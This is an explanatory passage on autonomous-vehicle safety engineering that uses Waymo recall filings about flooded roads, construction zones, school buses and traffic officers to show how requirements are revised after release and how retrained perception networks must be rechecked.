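Taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, have no driver to warn. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo taxi came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the taxi detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and drove into it. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

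A stricter limit on missed detections would not have prevented this, because the car detected the water. It responded wrongly to a danger it had recognised, though possibly with some uncertainty. The filing doesn't specify what depth of water, or what degree of uncertainty, should have made the car stop.

Waymo narrowed the ODD on the day of the incident, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude conditions with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) reported that service in San Antonio, where the incident took place, remained suspended. The first restrictions were apparently too narrow. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reported that Waymo also paused service in Georgia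 and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

The company's trouble with roadworks has lasted longer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's chronology:

- On 11 and 19 April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones, six times in all. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put countermeasures in place.
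- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.
- From 16 June, it installed software that recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one.
- On 25 June, freeway driving began to resume.

The filing gives two causes, which could occur separately or together. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and some gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Better training images might fix the recognition failure but not the mistaken priority.

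The June remedy was not enough. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News reports that three cars had entered a construction closure on Route 101 and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV will lift the ban only when Waymo shows that its fixes work. Waymo stopped freeway rides in all its markets, although the order covers only California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

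Waymo filed another recall, for closed freeway lanes, on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reported the next day that the company was still working on the remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries from the incidents. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that the filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, in a fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The count is not enough to tell whether the June software reduced the error rate, because nobody has published how many closed lanes the cars handled correctly. The error-rate limit Waymo had set itself before it resumed freeway driving in June is also unknown.

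### Revising the requirement after release

Data collected in service can correct the figures used to set a requirement. Suppose the taxi fleet's records show that dense fog is present in 1.5% of critical encounters, not 0.5%. Even if the limit applies only to the average over all weather, the fog monitor must now recognise 90% of foggy encounters instead of 70%. A monitor that recognises 80% met the old requirement but fails the new one, even though neither it nor the detector has got worse.

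Experience can also show that a requirement is incomplete. The second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November concerns people who direct traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, it followed a crash in May 2026, when a Waymo car stopped at an officer's signal. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car drove on and hit another vehicle. A requirement to detect officers and obey their signals would not clearly cover this case. A revised version could require the car to keep obeying the last signal while the officer is out of sight.

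These corrections depend on someone noticing the failures. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD, and the regulator believes this may have led to under-reporting. A maker in that position could underestimate how common a dangerous condition is and how badly its system copes with it.

### Rechecking a retrained model

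Once developers know about a weakness, they can collect new images and retrain the network. ISO/PAS 8800 provides for this and, according to Hawkins's summary, requires the dataset life cycle to account for insufficiencies discovered in service. But retraining can change the network's response to any image, so it may miss people it used to detect.

Suppose the developers add thousands of foggy images to the training data. The taxi's miss rate in dense fog falls from 2% to 0.1%, but its miss rate in clear weather rises from 2 × 10^-5 to 6 × 10^-5, which is over the limit. A test of 60,000 encounters in clear weather would produce about 3.6 misses instead of 1.2, a difference that could easily be chance. The team can learn more by running both versions on the same recordings and examining every pedestrian the old network found and the new one missed.

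Changing one part of a system can also cause problems in a part that hasn't changed. Waymo's cars have a feature that stops them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's explanation, cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights then sometimes classified themselves as obstructing it or another priority vehicle, and drove on. The feature was older than the update, but the behaviour appeared only with the new prediction method.

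Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September 2025, and engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Its safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally before deciding on a recall, but the filing does not include the rate the board would have found acceptable.

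The correction may not have been enough. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after the company completed the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Both accounts can be true, since later updates may have solved a problem that the first one did not. NHTSA has not yet established what caused the later incidents.

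A team that retrains the taxi's detector therefore has to retest the software that uses its output, such as the tracker and the braking logic. It also has to retest the fog monitor if that monitor relies on the network's internal values, because retraining changes those values and the old alarm threshold may no longer suit them. The team also has to recheck the 30 km/h speed limit in fog, since the engineers based it on the distances at which the old network found people.
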